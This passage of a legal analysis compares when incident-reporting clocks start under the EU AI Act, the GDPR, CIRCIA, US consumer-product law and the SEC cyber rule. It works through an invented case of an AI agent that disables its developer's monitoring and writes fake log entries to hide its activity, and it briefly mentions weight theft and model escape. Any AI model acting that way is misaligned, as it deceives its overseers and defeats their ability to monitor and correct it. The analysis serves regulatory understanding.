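The law firm Latham & Watkins summarises the draft's timetable as 15 days from awareness, 10 if a death "may have been caused", and two for the most disruptive events. The words "may have been" fit the view that awareness can precede proof of the cause. But the summary gives the general rule as notifying without undue delay and within 15 days, and doesn't mention the causal link. In the example, a company that relied on that rule alone could plan to report on day 21, although its engineers' finding had made the report due on day 10.

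Until there is final guidance, the most developed interpretation of "aware" in EU law comes from data protection regulators, who apply the same word when enforcing the GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches.

### A duty that applies before the systems it covers

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026. It postpones the AI Act's rules for classifying systems as high-risk, and most of the duties of those systems' providers, to December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

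The postponement doesn't cover Article 73, which is in another chapter and has formally applied since August 2, 2026, the Act's general start date. But the article binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk don't yet apply, so the reporting duty probably covers nobody until December 2027.

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

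Under the Digital Omnibus, a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will generally send its reports to the AI Office rather than to national authorities. The triggers and maximum reporting times stay the same.

### Article 55 and the code of practice

Article 55 is the more important provision for companies that train frontier models, and it already applies. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers of models with systemic risk must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents. The reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities.

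The duty took effect on August 2, 2025, but providers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

"Without undue delay" sets neither a number of days nor the moment from which delay is measured. A provider that had all the facts for two months before reporting would have trouble defending itself. But one that spent three weeks checking whether its model was responsible could argue that the delay was not undue, and a regulator would have to dispute that on the facts of the particular case.

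The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies the missing numbers. Companies sign it voluntarily, and Article 55 lets them rely on such a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Its Safety and Security chapter sets four periods for an initial report:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the theft of model weights;
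- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious harm, for instance to health, property or the environment.

All four periods run from when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement in the incident, which is considerably different from awareness of the harm when the model is general-purpose. The maker of an emergency-call system has a limited number of customers, who are likely to complain when the system fails. The maker of a general-purpose model may have millions of users, and it never learns that most of the harm they do is connected with the model.

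Suppose attackers shut down a water company's control system on June 1, and the model provider's staff read about it the next day. On June 20, investigators tell the provider that the attackers used its model. On June 25, the provider confirms from its logs that the model wrote the code that caused the shutdown.

Under the code's trigger, the report is due on June 22. If the two days began with awareness of the harm, the report would be due on June 4. Providers would have to report every attack on a water company that reached the news, or investigate each one within two days to rule out their models' involvement. If the two days began only with proof of causation, the report would be due on June 27.

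Involvement is easier to establish than causation. On June 20 the provider might reasonably think the attackers would have succeeded without its model. That could be a good argument about responsibility, but it wouldn't delay the deadline, because the provider already knows the attackers used the model. Testing for knowledge of involvement would also help with Article 73, where awareness has to mean more than knowing of the harm but less than knowing its cause.

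The code's trigger is weak because it depends on information a provider may never receive. If the investigators had said nothing and the provider had not searched its logs, the two days would not have begun. The problem is worse for a model whose weights anyone can download, since the provider has no logs of what other people do with it. Article 55 partly addresses this with the words "keep track of", which seem to require some effort to find out about incidents, though they don't specify how much.

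When weights are stolen, the provider learns of the incident and its model's involvement at the same time. If thieves copy the weights on March 1 and a provider that signed the code finds out on March 3, its report is due on March 8. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the AI Office also treats the theft of model parameters, or a model's escape with them, as a serious incident under Article 55. Nobody has to be injured first, whereas under the three state laws the same theft becomes reportable only after it has led to death or injury, which in the earlier example meant July at the soonest.

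An agent that switches off monitoring and writes false log entries may have caused a critical safety incident under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, where the deception category requires no injury. But it has not obviously caused any of the harms listed in the EU Act. A regulator could plausibly argue that a model disabling its developer's monitoring is a serious cybersecurity breach. If that argument fails, no EU incident deadline starts, no matter how early the developer becomes aware of what the agent did.

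## Awareness in the 72-hour rule for personal data breaches

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018, and its deadline for reporting a breach starts when an organization becomes aware of it. Like the AI Act, the GDPR doesn't define awareness, but regulators have explained the term in guidance and applied it to a company that reported late.

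*Article 33 Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority* sets the deadline for the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use people's data. The controller must notify the data protection regulator without undue delay and, "where feasible", within 72 hours of "having become aware" of a personal data breach. A breach is any security failure that leads to the loss, destruction or alteration of personal data, or lets someone see the data without permission. The controller doesn't have to notify the regulator if the breach is unlikely to result in a risk to people's rights and freedoms.

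The 72 hours are a maximum, so a controller that has its report ready after ten hours but sends it after seventy has arguably delayed unduly.

Many controllers pass data to a *processor*, an organisation that handles it on their behalf, such as a payroll company. A processor that becomes aware of a breach must tell the controller without undue delay, but Article 33 sets no limit in hours. Suppose a payroll company finds on Monday that someone has copied a client's staff records, and tells the client on Thursday. The client's report is due on Sunday if the client becomes aware only when it is told, but on that same Thursday if the payroll company's knowledge counts as the client's.

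### A reasonable degree of certainty

The main guidance on awareness is *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023), published by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators. Under the guidelines, a controller is aware once it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. The Board's predecessor adopted the original guidelines in 2017, and the 2023 version changed little except a paragraph on organisations outside the EU.

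The Board applies the test to several situations:

- **A lost USB key.** The controller is aware when it realises that an unencrypted key is missing. It may never learn whether anyone read the files, but it no longer has them, and that loss is itself a breach.
- **A misdirected file.** Somebody tells the controller that they have received a customer's data by accident and provides evidence. The controller is aware at once.
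- **A possible intrusion.** The controller detects a possible intruder in its network. It becomes aware when it has checked the system and confirmed that the incident compromised personal data.
- **A ransom demand.** A criminal claims to have hacked the controller and asks for money. The controller becomes aware after checking its system and confirming the attack.
- **A suspicious email.** A customer reports an email that impersonates the controller and contains real details of his account. The controller becomes aware after a short investigation finds an intrusion and evidence of unauthorised access.

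The difference between these cases is the evidence the controller holds, not the source of the first warning. The stranger with the misdirected file and the criminal with the ransom note both contact the controller from outside, but only the stranger includes proof.

After the first warning, the Board allows "a short period of investigation", during which the controller may not count as aware. The investigation should start as soon as possible and, except in exceptional cases, finish soon after the warning. If a controller neglects a warning and the breach turns out to be real, a regulator could treat the neglect as a failure to notify.

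The Board does not say how many days a "short" investigation can last. Replying to the Board's consultation in *Comments on Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR*, Tavares called "aware" a bit vague and questioned the word "short". He also asked whether a controller has to document when it became aware or can just state the date. The final guidelines still describe the length of the investigation only with words such as "short" and "brief", so a controller that takes a week to check a suspicious login can't know in advance whether a regulator will accept the delay.

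A controller can't avoid its duty to notify by failing to look for breaches. The GDPR requires measures that can establish immediately whether a breach has taken place, and the Board infers that controllers must make sure they become aware of breaches in good time. It suggests tools that analyse logs and generate alerts, and it expects every report of a security event to reach somebody responsible for dealing with it. A company without adequate measures may commit two infringements, poor security and failure to notify. Failure to notify alone can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover.

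The Board also separates awareness of a breach from the assessment of its risk. Under the guidelines, the controller uses the 72 hours to judge whether the breach is serious enough to report. The law firm Wyrick Robbins draws the same conclusion from the Board's separate guidelines on examples of breaches, and warns companies that they probably can't delay the start of the clock by investigating and assessing the risk first.

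### How close this comes to reasonable belief

The Board's test is worded differently from the reasonable-belief trigger in Illinois, but both usually start the clock on a similar date. A first alert is normally not enough under either test, and neither requires a finished investigation. The word "reasonable" makes it hard for a company to rely on doubts that nobody else would share.

"Certainty" sounds more demanding than "belief", and the difference could delay the start of the clock by a few days. Suppose that on Monday a company detects an intruder on a server that holds its customer database. On Tuesday it sees in its logs that a large volume of data left the server overnight. On Thursday forensic specialists recover a copy of what the intruder took and find customer records in it. A reasonable person would believe on Tuesday that a breach had occurred. But the company could point to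 the Board's intrusion example, in which the controller *confirms* the breach, and argue that it became aware only on Thursday.

Tuesday is the better date of awareness. The Board expects a quick first investigation to establish that a breach has occurred and a more detailed one to follow, and the work that ended on Thursday looks like the detailed investigation. A mistaken report would also do the company little harm, because the Board attaches no penalty to reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach.

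If the Board's test applied to the AI agent that falsified its developer's logs, the developer would become aware on day 9, when its engineer recovered the agent's commands. The clock would start then, well before the committee's decision on day 30. A regulator might ask why the developer took five days after the alert on day 4 to become aware.

### The Twitter decision

On December 15, 2020, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2020) announced that it had fined Twitter International Company €450,000 for reporting a breach late and documenting it inadequately. The company was the controller, and its processor was Twitter Inc., the American company in the same group.

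The breach came from a software bug that made protected accounts unprotected when users changed their email address in Twitter's Android app. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Decision exercising corrective powers made under the Data Protection Act 2018* (2021), a summary of the case, the bug affected at least 88,726 users in the EU and the wider European Economic Area. The dates below come from the summary and the Data Protection Commission's full decision (2020), and the last column adds 72 hours to each date.

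| Date | Event | 72 hours later |
|---|---|---|
| November 4, 2014 | The bug enters the software | November 7, 2014 |
| December 26, 2018 | An outside contractor receives a report of the bug | December 29, 2018 |
| December 29, 2018 | The contractor sends its assessment to Twitter Inc. | January 1, 2019 |
| January 2, 2019 | Twitter Inc.'s security team reviews it | January 5, 2019 |
| January 3, 2019 | Twitter Inc.'s lawyers assess it as a potential personal data breach | January 6, 2019 |
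| January 4, 2019 | Twitter Inc. opens an incident ticket but leaves out the controller's data protection officer | January 7, 2019 |
| January 7, 2019 | The data protection officer hears of the incident at a weekly meeting | January 10, 2019 |
| January 8, 2019 | The controller notifies the regulator | |

A data protection officer oversees an organisation's compliance with data protection law. Twitter Inc.'s written procedure required staff to add this officer to the ticket, but the engineer who opened the ticket missed the step.

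Twitter argued that the controller became aware on January 7, when its data protection officer heard of the breach, so the report came two days before the deadline. The regulator accepted that the controller was not actually aware before then, but found that it *ought* to have been aware by January 3 at the latest, which made the report two days late.

Twitter's argument had support in the Board's guidelines, which say a controller should "in principle" count as aware once its processor has informed it. Article 33 also separately requires processors to notify controllers of breaches. On the most literal reading, a controller that hasn't been told of a breach isn't aware of it, and if it has poor arrangements with its processor, it has broken a different rule. Twitter made the related objection that, by relying on the GDPR's other duties, the regulator was in effect investigating whether the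 company had complied with them.

The regulator replied that it was using those duties only to interpret Article 33. A controller is responsible for its processor and must have effective measures for finding out about breaches. If its deadline depended on the processor doing its job, a failure in the arrangements between them would delay the report, and Article 33 would be least effective for controllers with the worst arrangements.

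That reasoning is persuasive when the controller and processor belong to the same corporate group, which could otherwise gain time through its own slow internal communication. It is harsher on a small business whose large cloud provider doesn't report a breach to it for a week. The law firm Goodwin Procter calls the principle "constructive awareness" and concludes that a processor's failure doesn't excuse controllers from their obligations. The Board nevertheless kept its "in principle" sentence in the 2023 guidelines, more than two years after the decision. The sentence and the decision are compatible if the clock normally starts when the processor tells the controller, with an exception for a serious failure to pass on the news.

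The choice of January 3 also shows how little certainty may be enough. Twitter said repeatedly that its lawyers had concluded only that the bug "may" or "might" be a personal data breach. The regulator still thought Twitter Inc. appeared to have reached a reasonable degree of certainty that day. One of Twitter's own submissions supported this view by describing January 3 as the point at which "a formal breach had been identified".

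The regulator also criticised an earlier delay. The contractor's assessment reached Twitter Inc. on a Saturday, and nobody there reviewed it until the following Wednesday, after New Year's Day. Twitter called this reasonable because the contractor had rated the bug as low risk and three of the four days were holidays. The regulator disagreed because Twitter's service and the risk to users both continue during holidays. It didn't move the date of awareness back to December, and didn't need to, because the report was already late when counted from January 3.

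The regulator's investigator concluded that it was impossible to tell from the company's documents whether the report was on time. The original notification form described the report as late and explained that "Twitter" hadn't appreciated how serious the bug was until January 3. The company later said it had been applying an internal target, which counted the 72 hours from when any employee in the group confirmed a breach. No record made at the time showed when the controller found out, because the data protection officer had heard the news in conversation.

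Article 33 requires controllers to document breaches well enough for a regulator to verify compliance, and the regulator found that the controller had separately infringed this duty. Among other gaps, the main record omitted the problems that had delayed news of the breach from reaching the controller. A deadline that depends on knowledge needs such a rule because the company holds nearly all the evidence of what it knew.

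### Reporting before the investigation is complete

Article 33 lets the controller report in phases, sending what it knows within 72 hours and adding the rest "without undue further delay". This addresses a common objection to starting the clock early, that the first report will be incomplete, or even wrong.

The first report should describe the breach, its likely consequences and the controller's response, and give a contact. It should also say roughly how many people and records the breach affects, if the controller can estimate this. The Board recommends telling the regulator at the outset that more information will follow, so that the two can agree on how and when to provide it. If the investigation finds that no breach occurred, the controller can update the regulator. In the Board's example, a controller reports a lost USB key, finds it misfiled in its offices and asks to amend the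 notification.

A controller can also miss the 72-hour deadline without necessarily breaking the law, because the deadline applies only "where feasible". A late report must include reasons for the delay, and the Board doesn't want late reports to become routine. The Board describes a controller that discovers one breach and, while investigating it, detects several similar ones. Reporting each separately would be burdensome, so the controller may combine them in one notification, even if this takes longer than 72 hours. The breaches must involve the same type of data, breached in the same way over a fairly short time.

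Phased reporting weakens the case for letting a company finish its analysis before it reports, because the regulator learns of the breach early and the company still gets time to investigate. But early reporting also produces more reports for the regulator's staff to read, many of them short on detail and some about incidents that turn out to be harmless. The EU is now trying to reduce the number of reports by changing which breaches must be reported.

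### The proposed move to 96 hours

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. This proposal is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is already law. According to LexBlog (2025), the amended Article 33 would give controllers 96 hours instead of 72 to notify the regulator, and would require notification only if a breach is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. At present, controllers must notify unless the breach is unlikely to result in a risk.

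The EU's member states agreed their position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that their text keeps both changes. The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, which had not yet adopted a position in late October, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026). Until the two agree, the 72-hour deadline and the lower risk threshold remain the law.

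Hickman, a lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026), expects the extra day to make very little difference for most companies, because the first report will be general anyway and the details will follow. The higher threshold would do more than the extra day to reduce the number of reports. A company that lost a file of customers' names and email addresses might have to report it now, because some risk is hard to rule out, but would not have to under the new rule if a high risk was unlikely.

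Neither change is meant to alter the trigger. The recital on breach notices in the Council of the EU's compromise draft of May 2026, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), explains the higher threshold as a way to reduce the burden on controllers and doesn't mention awareness. The threshold could still affect the trigger indirectly, depending on the final wording. Article 33 currently requires awareness of a breach and treats low risk as an exception, so the controller can assess the risk after the clock has started. If the new text made high risk part of the description of a reportable breach, a controller could argue that it wasn't aware of such a breach until it had assessed the risk.

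Suppose a company is reasonably certain on Tuesday that someone has copied one of its databases, and finds on Friday that the copy includes unencrypted medical records. The report is due on Saturday if the 96 hours start on Tuesday, but not until the following Tuesday if they start when the company recognises the high risk. Under the draft, the Board would publish a list of circumstances in which a breach is likely to result in a high risk, and a company that found its breach on the list would find it hard to claim that it needed weeks of analysis. Controllers would still have to document the breaches they didn't report, so a regulator could check their assessments afterwards.

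### Reading "discovering" in the same way

California's SB 53 doesn't define "discovering". EU guidance offers a tested way to decide when an organisation knew of an incident, though it doesn't bind Californian courts or agencies. Under the Board's approach, a developer would discover an incident when it was reasonably certain of what had happened, after a short investigation that it had to start promptly.

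For the agent that falsified its logs, this puts discovery on day 9 and the report on day 24. If the day 4 alert had gone unread until day 8, the reasoning in the Twitter decision could move discovery back to day 5, when a diligent developer would have had the same facts. The report would then be due on day 20. The developer could not wait for the committee's decision on day 30 and report on day 45. California's longer period makes the early start easier to defend, because a developer would have 15 days after reaching reasonable certainty to work out the details, compared with three under the GDPR.

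The Twitter part of the comparison is less certain than the rest because the Irish regulator relied on the GDPR's express duties to detect breaches and supervise processors. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but that is a weaker basis for treating a developer as having discovered something it never saw.

The two laws also differ in what the organisation has to know. Under Article 33, the controller can assess the risk while the clock runs, but in SB 53's deception category the increase in risk is part of the definition of an incident. Applying the GDPR's approach to SB 53 would therefore produce the day 24 deadline only if a court read "discovering" as finding out what the model did, and let the developer assess the risk during the 15 days that follow.

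## Reasonable belief as a test of the facts in hand

In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour notification clock starts when a developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred. Lawmakers in both states used this wording instead of "aware". In New York, a determination can also start the clock.

"Reasonable belief" combines a subjective question about which facts the developer learned with an objective question about what a reasonable person would conclude from them. Two companies with identical incidents can therefore have different deadlines if one finds the evidence sooner.

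But a developer can't keep the clock from starting by declining to draw a conclusion. Suppose that in the invented case, once the engineer has recovered the agent's commands on day 9, the company's lawyers tell staff not to call the event an incident until an outside firm has reviewed it. That instruction doesn't change what the company has learned or what the commands show. If the commands were enough for a reasonable belief, the report is still due on day 12.

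The developer can still argue about the facts. It may say that the commands sat in storage for nine days before anyone read them, so it had not learned of them during that time. It may say that the decisive piece of evidence arrived later than the authority claims. Or it may accept the authority's dates but deny that the facts pointed to a *critical safety incident*, since the deception category also requires a judgement about catastrophic risk.

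In Illinois, the company would have this argument with the Attorney General, who alone can enforce the law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The evidence would be alert times, tickets and messages between engineers. The law also protects covered employees who disclose violations, so an engineer who called the event deception on day 9 might later testify to that. By then everyone will know how the matter ended, which makes a weak clue look stronger. A fair court would have to ignore whatever the company learned after the date in dispute.

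### How quickly belief forms under CIRCIA

A federal law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), uses a similar test for cyberattacks. It will require a company in a sector such as energy, health care or finance to report a substantial cyber incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of when the company "reasonably believes" that the incident has occurred. CISA's proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), sets out when the agency expects a company to form that belief.

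The agency declined to define the term or tie it to a fixed stage of an incident. A company can form this belief at once, for example when it is locked out of its systems and receives a ransom demand. More often, it needs some preliminary analysis to rule out harmless causes or see how far the damage extends. In most cases this should take "hours, not days", and technical experts rather than executives would generally do it. The proposed rule would require companies to start the analysis as soon as reasonably practicable after becoming aware of an incident.

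By that standard, the developer in the invented case was slow, since it took five days to get from the alert to the commands. CISA expects few, if any, cases in which a company must complete an extended investigation before it can form a reasonable belief. The developer could argue that its case was one of the few if recovering the commands took five days of steady work, but it would struggle to do so if the engineer had spent three of those days on something else. The committee's decision on day 30 would come far too late, because the engineers would already have formed the belief.

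CIRCIA's wording is looser than that of the state laws in that a company "reasonably believes" something only if it actually believes it. On a literal reading, the clock might never start if managers sincerely misread the evidence. The agency's explanation doesn't quite resolve this. The agency calls the moment of belief "subjective", but in the same sentence it refers to when a company *should have* reasonably believed, which is an objective question. In New York and Illinois, the clock starts once the developer learns the facts, even if it doesn't hold the belief.

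Before drafting the proposal, CISA asked for views, and many respondents wanted the clock to start later. Microsoft and the National Electrical Manufacturers Association were among those suggesting that "reasonable belief" should mean the company had confirmed or validated the incident. A few others said the moment of reasonable belief might not be clear at the time and asked for a case-by-case approach. CISA declined to require confirmation. It considers reasonable belief "a much lower threshold" and reasoned that Congress would have said so explicitly if it had wanted the clock to wait for confirmation. This reasoning is stronger in New York, where the legislature used both "determination" and "reasonable belief" in one sentence and presumably meant different things by them.

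The Federation of American Hospitals (FAH) wanted a hospital to have a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred and also "ample opportunity to assess" whether it was substantial before the clock started. The agency's preliminary analysis does include finding out how serious the impact is, but within hours. AI developers will probably make the same request, since "materially increased catastrophic risk" is harder to assess than a hospital's loss of its patient records.

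Reasonable belief still requires more than suspicion. JD Supra contrasts the proposal with the Defense Department's rule for its contractors, which covers activity that "may have" occurred. Under that wording, the hypothetical alert on day 4 might be enough to start the clock.

The proposed federal form would also ask for the date on which the company detected the incident, which the state laws don't list.

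None of this is in force. Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026) reports that the agency missed its statutory deadline of October 2025 and then a target of May 2026. The agency sent a final rule to the White House on October 1, 2026, where it was still under review on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects the rule to take effect in early 2027. The final text could treat reasonable belief differently, and it wouldn't bind a court interpreting a state AI law. But the 2024 proposal is a detailed official account of how fast such a belief should form, and a state lawyer would have good reason to cite it.

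### A ceiling on investigation

American manufacturers and sellers of consumer goods have worked under a comparable trigger for decades. Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires them to notify the Consumer Product Safety Commission when they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that, for example, a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. They must give this notice within 24 hours of obtaining the information.

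As in Illinois, when the clock starts depends on the information a firm has and what that information supports. The Commission's regulations also set time limits for the steps before the report. A firm that isn't sure whether it must report can investigate, normally for no more than 10 working days. Under *Time computations*, the section on counting days, the Commission treats a firm as having information once an employee "capable of appreciating the significance of the information" receives it. Ordinarily, that employee has at most five days as a reasonable time to get the information to the chief executive or the official responsible for reporting. Weekends and holidays don't count.

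Suppose these limits applied to the invented case and day 4 was a Wednesday. The engineer recovers the commands on day 9, a Monday. The responsible executive should ordinarily have them by day 16, the following Monday, and the report would be due on day 17. If the engineer told the executive immediately, the report would be due on day 10.

If the evidence stayed ambiguous, the company might take five working days from the alert to pass the information up and ten more to investigate. The investigation would then end on day 25, and if it supported a report, that report would be due on day 26. Even on this generous calculation, the deadline falls before the committee's decision on day 30.

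The AI laws in New York and Illinois set no such limit on investigation time. On day 40, a developer there could still say that it was investigating and did not yet have enough facts to form a reasonable belief. An authority could challenge that only by arguing that the evidence was sufficient. Under the consumer rule, it could first ask why the investigation had taken more than 10 working days.

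Companies may treat a ceiling as an allowance. A firm with overwhelming evidence on the second day might feel entitled to wait the other eight, even though the regulations start the 24 hours as soon as the information supports the conclusion. CISA's "hours, not days" is shorter but less definite.

The date a duty began can matter to both sides. In *United States v. Spectrum Brands*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2019, a company had received complaints about coffee pots whose handles broke but didn't report them to the Commission until 2012. The government said the duty to report had arisen years earlier. The company argued that, if so, the government had sued too late, because more than five years had passed since the violation began. The court disagreed, holding that a failure to report continues until the firm reports or knows that the Commission has been adequately informed,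 so a firm can't escape the penalty by keeping quiet for long enough.

### Two engineers and one log

In the invented case, two engineers examine the alert on day 4. The log entries don't match what the machines were doing. One engineer thinks the agent hid its activity. Her colleague thinks the logging software crashed and its recovery script filled the gap with made-up entries. The agent was doing ordinary work, so nobody can explain the entries as part of a test.

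On day 4, the colleague has the better argument, because most such alerts have dull causes. Suppose that 99 out of 100 come from faults. By day 9, the engineers have found that the command to stop monitoring came from the agent's own session. Suppose a record like that appears in 90% of real deceptions and in 0.5% of faults, perhaps because a faulty system sometimes attributes a command to the wrong session. They also find that the false entries closely imitate normal activity, which happens in 80% of deceptions and 5% of faults. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the probabilities change as follows:

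| Evidence so far | Odds of deception against a fault | Probability of deception |
|---|---|---|
| The alert alone | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| The agent's session issued the command | 1.8 to 1 | 65% |
| The false entries imitate normal activity | 29 to 1 | 97% |

The percentages are made up, and no court would calculate like this. New York and Illinois don't set a percentage for reasonable belief. But the example shows how a belief that would have been rash on day 4 can be reasonable on day 9, before anyone has confirmed it.

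Some evidence would be particularly useful in deciding between the engineers:

- **A rerun without the agent.** If the logging software crashes and its script writes similar entries again, the colleague is probably right.
- **Logs from other machines.** The same false entries on a machine that never ran an agent would also point to a fault.
- **The agent's recorded reasoning.** A passage about avoiding the monitor would strongly support deception, though its absence would prove little.
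- **The order of events.** A script that repairs a gap runs after the crash. Entries written before monitoring stopped need another explanation.

The colleague may instead accept that the agent wrote the entries and call this a "malfunction" only because a flaw in its training made it do so. That wouldn't take the event outside the definition, which covers a model's use of deceptive techniques whether or not the developer intended them. Almost any model that deceives its developer is malfunctioning in this sense. He would have a better point if the agent had switched off the monitor to free memory, because the definition requires deception *to subvert* controls or monitoring, which suggests that purpose matters.

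Suppose the engineers, both competent and honest, still disagree on day 9. "A reasonable belief" could mean a belief that a reasonable person *could* hold, in which case one sensible engineer who sees deception is enough to start the clock. It could also mean the belief that a reasonable person *would* hold, in which case the colleague's doubts count if they are reasonable too. The word "establish" favours the second reading, since facts that only permit a belief hardly establish it. Even on that reading, the engineers needn't agree, because the colleague's doubts matter only while his explanation fits the evidence.

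The belief that the agent deceived its developer therefore becomes reasonable on day 9, when the engineers know that the agent issued the command and that the entries imitate normal activity. If the colleague can name a known bug that produces both results, the developer can fairly take a few hours, perhaps a day, to test for it. The clock has already started if he can say only that software does strange things.

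A developer that wants a later date would do better to argue about the increase in catastrophic risk, which a rerun or a recovered command might not settle.

### Premature and excessive reports

The main objection to such an early trigger is that companies will report too soon and too often. According to the *Cross sector Letter on CIRCIA Implementation* (2024), Representative Yvette Clarke said during the debate over CIRCIA that Congress "did not intend to subject everyone or every incident to reporting". The technology trade association ITI warned that the proposal would lead companies to overreport minor incidents and could obscure significant trends with irrelevant data, according to MeriTalk.

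In SIFMA's *CIRCIA Reporting Requirements Comment Letter* (2024), four banking groups wrote that companies tend to overreport because they fear that authorities will second-guess them. As an example, they cited the SEC's cyber disclosure rule, under which companies had reported incidents that they had found immaterial or hadn't yet assessed.

The example is good evidence that companies overreport, but it is weak evidence against a reasonable-belief trigger because the SEC's deadline runs from a company's own determination that an incident is material. Those companies could have waited, but they reported anyway. The associations' complaint was about CISA's definition of an incident, in which "substantial" and "serious" have no precise meaning. AI developers face the same problem with "materially increased catastrophic risk", and a later trigger wouldn't make that phrase clearer.

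A large developer also risks a heavy fine in New York or Illinois if it reports late, while a mistaken report takes some staff time and may cause some embarrassment. Lawyers will therefore usually advise a developer in doubt to report.

According to SIFMA, CISA expected 15,812 incident reports on critical infrastructure through 2033, which the associations thought far too low. The volume should be more manageable for AI because few companies are frontier developers. But each may run a great many agents, and minor deceptions could be common. If developers reported every agent that misdescribed its work, a small state office would have trouble finding the reports that mattered.

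A better answer to the objection about premature reports is that developers can amend them. The state laws allow this, and the federal proposal shows how it might work. CISA would generally accept "unknown at this time" as a good-faith answer to many questions in a first report. The company would later fill the gaps in a supplemental report, and could use the same procedure to explain that the incident hadn't met the definition after all. In the invented case, the developer could report on day 12 what the agent did and say that it was still investigating the cause. If the colleague's bug turned up on day 15, the developer could correct the report.

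Amending a report later doesn't reduce the time engineers spend on the first version. Gas and oil groups argued in the American Gas Association's *CIRCIA NPRM Comments* (2024) that the amount of information required within 72 hours could interfere with the response to an attack. They proposed a shorter first report, limited to the incident's impact, its estimated timeline and the technical traces of the attack, with the rest to follow in phases. They didn't ask for a later trigger. Their proposal seems the right remedy, because it keeps the early warning and removes most of the work from the first report.

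Confidentiality addresses a different concern, that a mistaken report will damage a company's reputation or reveal its weaknesses. CIRCIA exempts reports from federal, state and local public-records laws. A developer in New York or Illinois would have the same protection only if that state's law kept the report confidential.

Legal protection also doesn't keep intruders out. The American Gas Association and its co-signatories recalled that attackers had entered a CISA system holding chemical plants' security plans. CISA found no evidence that the attackers had taken data, but the groups considered this inconclusive because an intruder could have captured what was on the screen. A report explaining exactly how a model defeated its monitoring could also be useful to an intruder. A developer can reduce that risk by describing the event in its first report and withholding the method until the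 authority has a secure way to receive it.

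## Determination in the SEC rule and other rules that wait for a decision

A reasonable-belief trigger can start the deadline while people inside a company are still arguing about what happened. Several financial regulators chose to start it only after the company has decided. The best documented of their rules is from the SEC, the American securities regulator, and covers cyber incidents at publicly traded companies. It took effect on December 18, 2023, and the filings under it give some idea of how quickly companies reach the decision that starts the clock.

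The rule is Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which these companies use to announce important events between their regular reports. Investors, customers, competitors and possibly the attackers read the form, so a company has more reason to hesitate over it than over a report that only an authority sees.

### From discovery to filing

The release in which the SEC (2023) adopted the rule sets out this sequence:

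1. The company discovers a cyber incident. No filing deadline starts yet.
2. It gathers information until it can judge whether the incident is material. It must reach that judgement "without unreasonable delay" after discovery.
3. It determines that the incident is material.
4. Within four business days of the determination, it files the form, describing the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or reasonably likely material impact on the company.
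5. If some of this is still unknown, the company says so, and files an amendment within four business days of finding it out.

A fact counts as *material* when reasonable shareholders would be substantially likely to give it weight in an investment decision, or when it would significantly change the "total mix" of available information. The test comes from Supreme Court cases on securities law. It isn't only about money, and the SEC also mentions damage to a company's reputation or customer relationships and the possibility of lawsuits. Companies should resolve doubts about materiality in favour of investors.

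This definition is objective because it depends on what a reasonable shareholder would think, but the clock starts when the company reaches its own conclusion. Suppose a retailer learns that thieves have copied all its customers' records. A reasonable shareholder might consider the theft important straight away, but the four business days start only when the retailer decides that the theft is important.

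In the invented case of the AI agent that falsified its developer's logs, the engineer recovered the agent's commands on Monday, day 9, and the committee reached its conclusion on Monday, day 30. Under the SEC's trigger and period, the filing would be due on Friday, day 34.

### Why the SEC chose this trigger

Gerding (2023), then director of the SEC division that reviews company filings, explained that a company often can't determine materiality on the day it discovers an incident. A four-day deadline from discovery would make some companies disclose an incident before they knew whether it mattered to shareholders.

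The SEC also reasoned that a company that has just judged an incident material has already worked out most of what the form asks for, including the likely financial effect, so four business days should be enough to write it down. Other events on Form 8-K have the same deadline.

The proposal drew more than 150 comment letters, and many asked for a later deadline. Some commenters wanted the clock to start only once the company had contained the attack. Others suggested a deadline of 15 business days or 30 days, or disclosure in quarterly and annual reports. The SEC decided not to wait for containment because it had already cut from the required disclosure the technical details that might help an attacker. It rejected periodic reports because a company that determined materiality early in a quarter would report at about the same time as one that did so at the end.

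A few commenters proposed a numerical trigger, such as an incident that affects a set percentage of revenue. That would leave a company with much less to decide. The SEC objected that some serious harms, particularly to reputation, would never cross the threshold.

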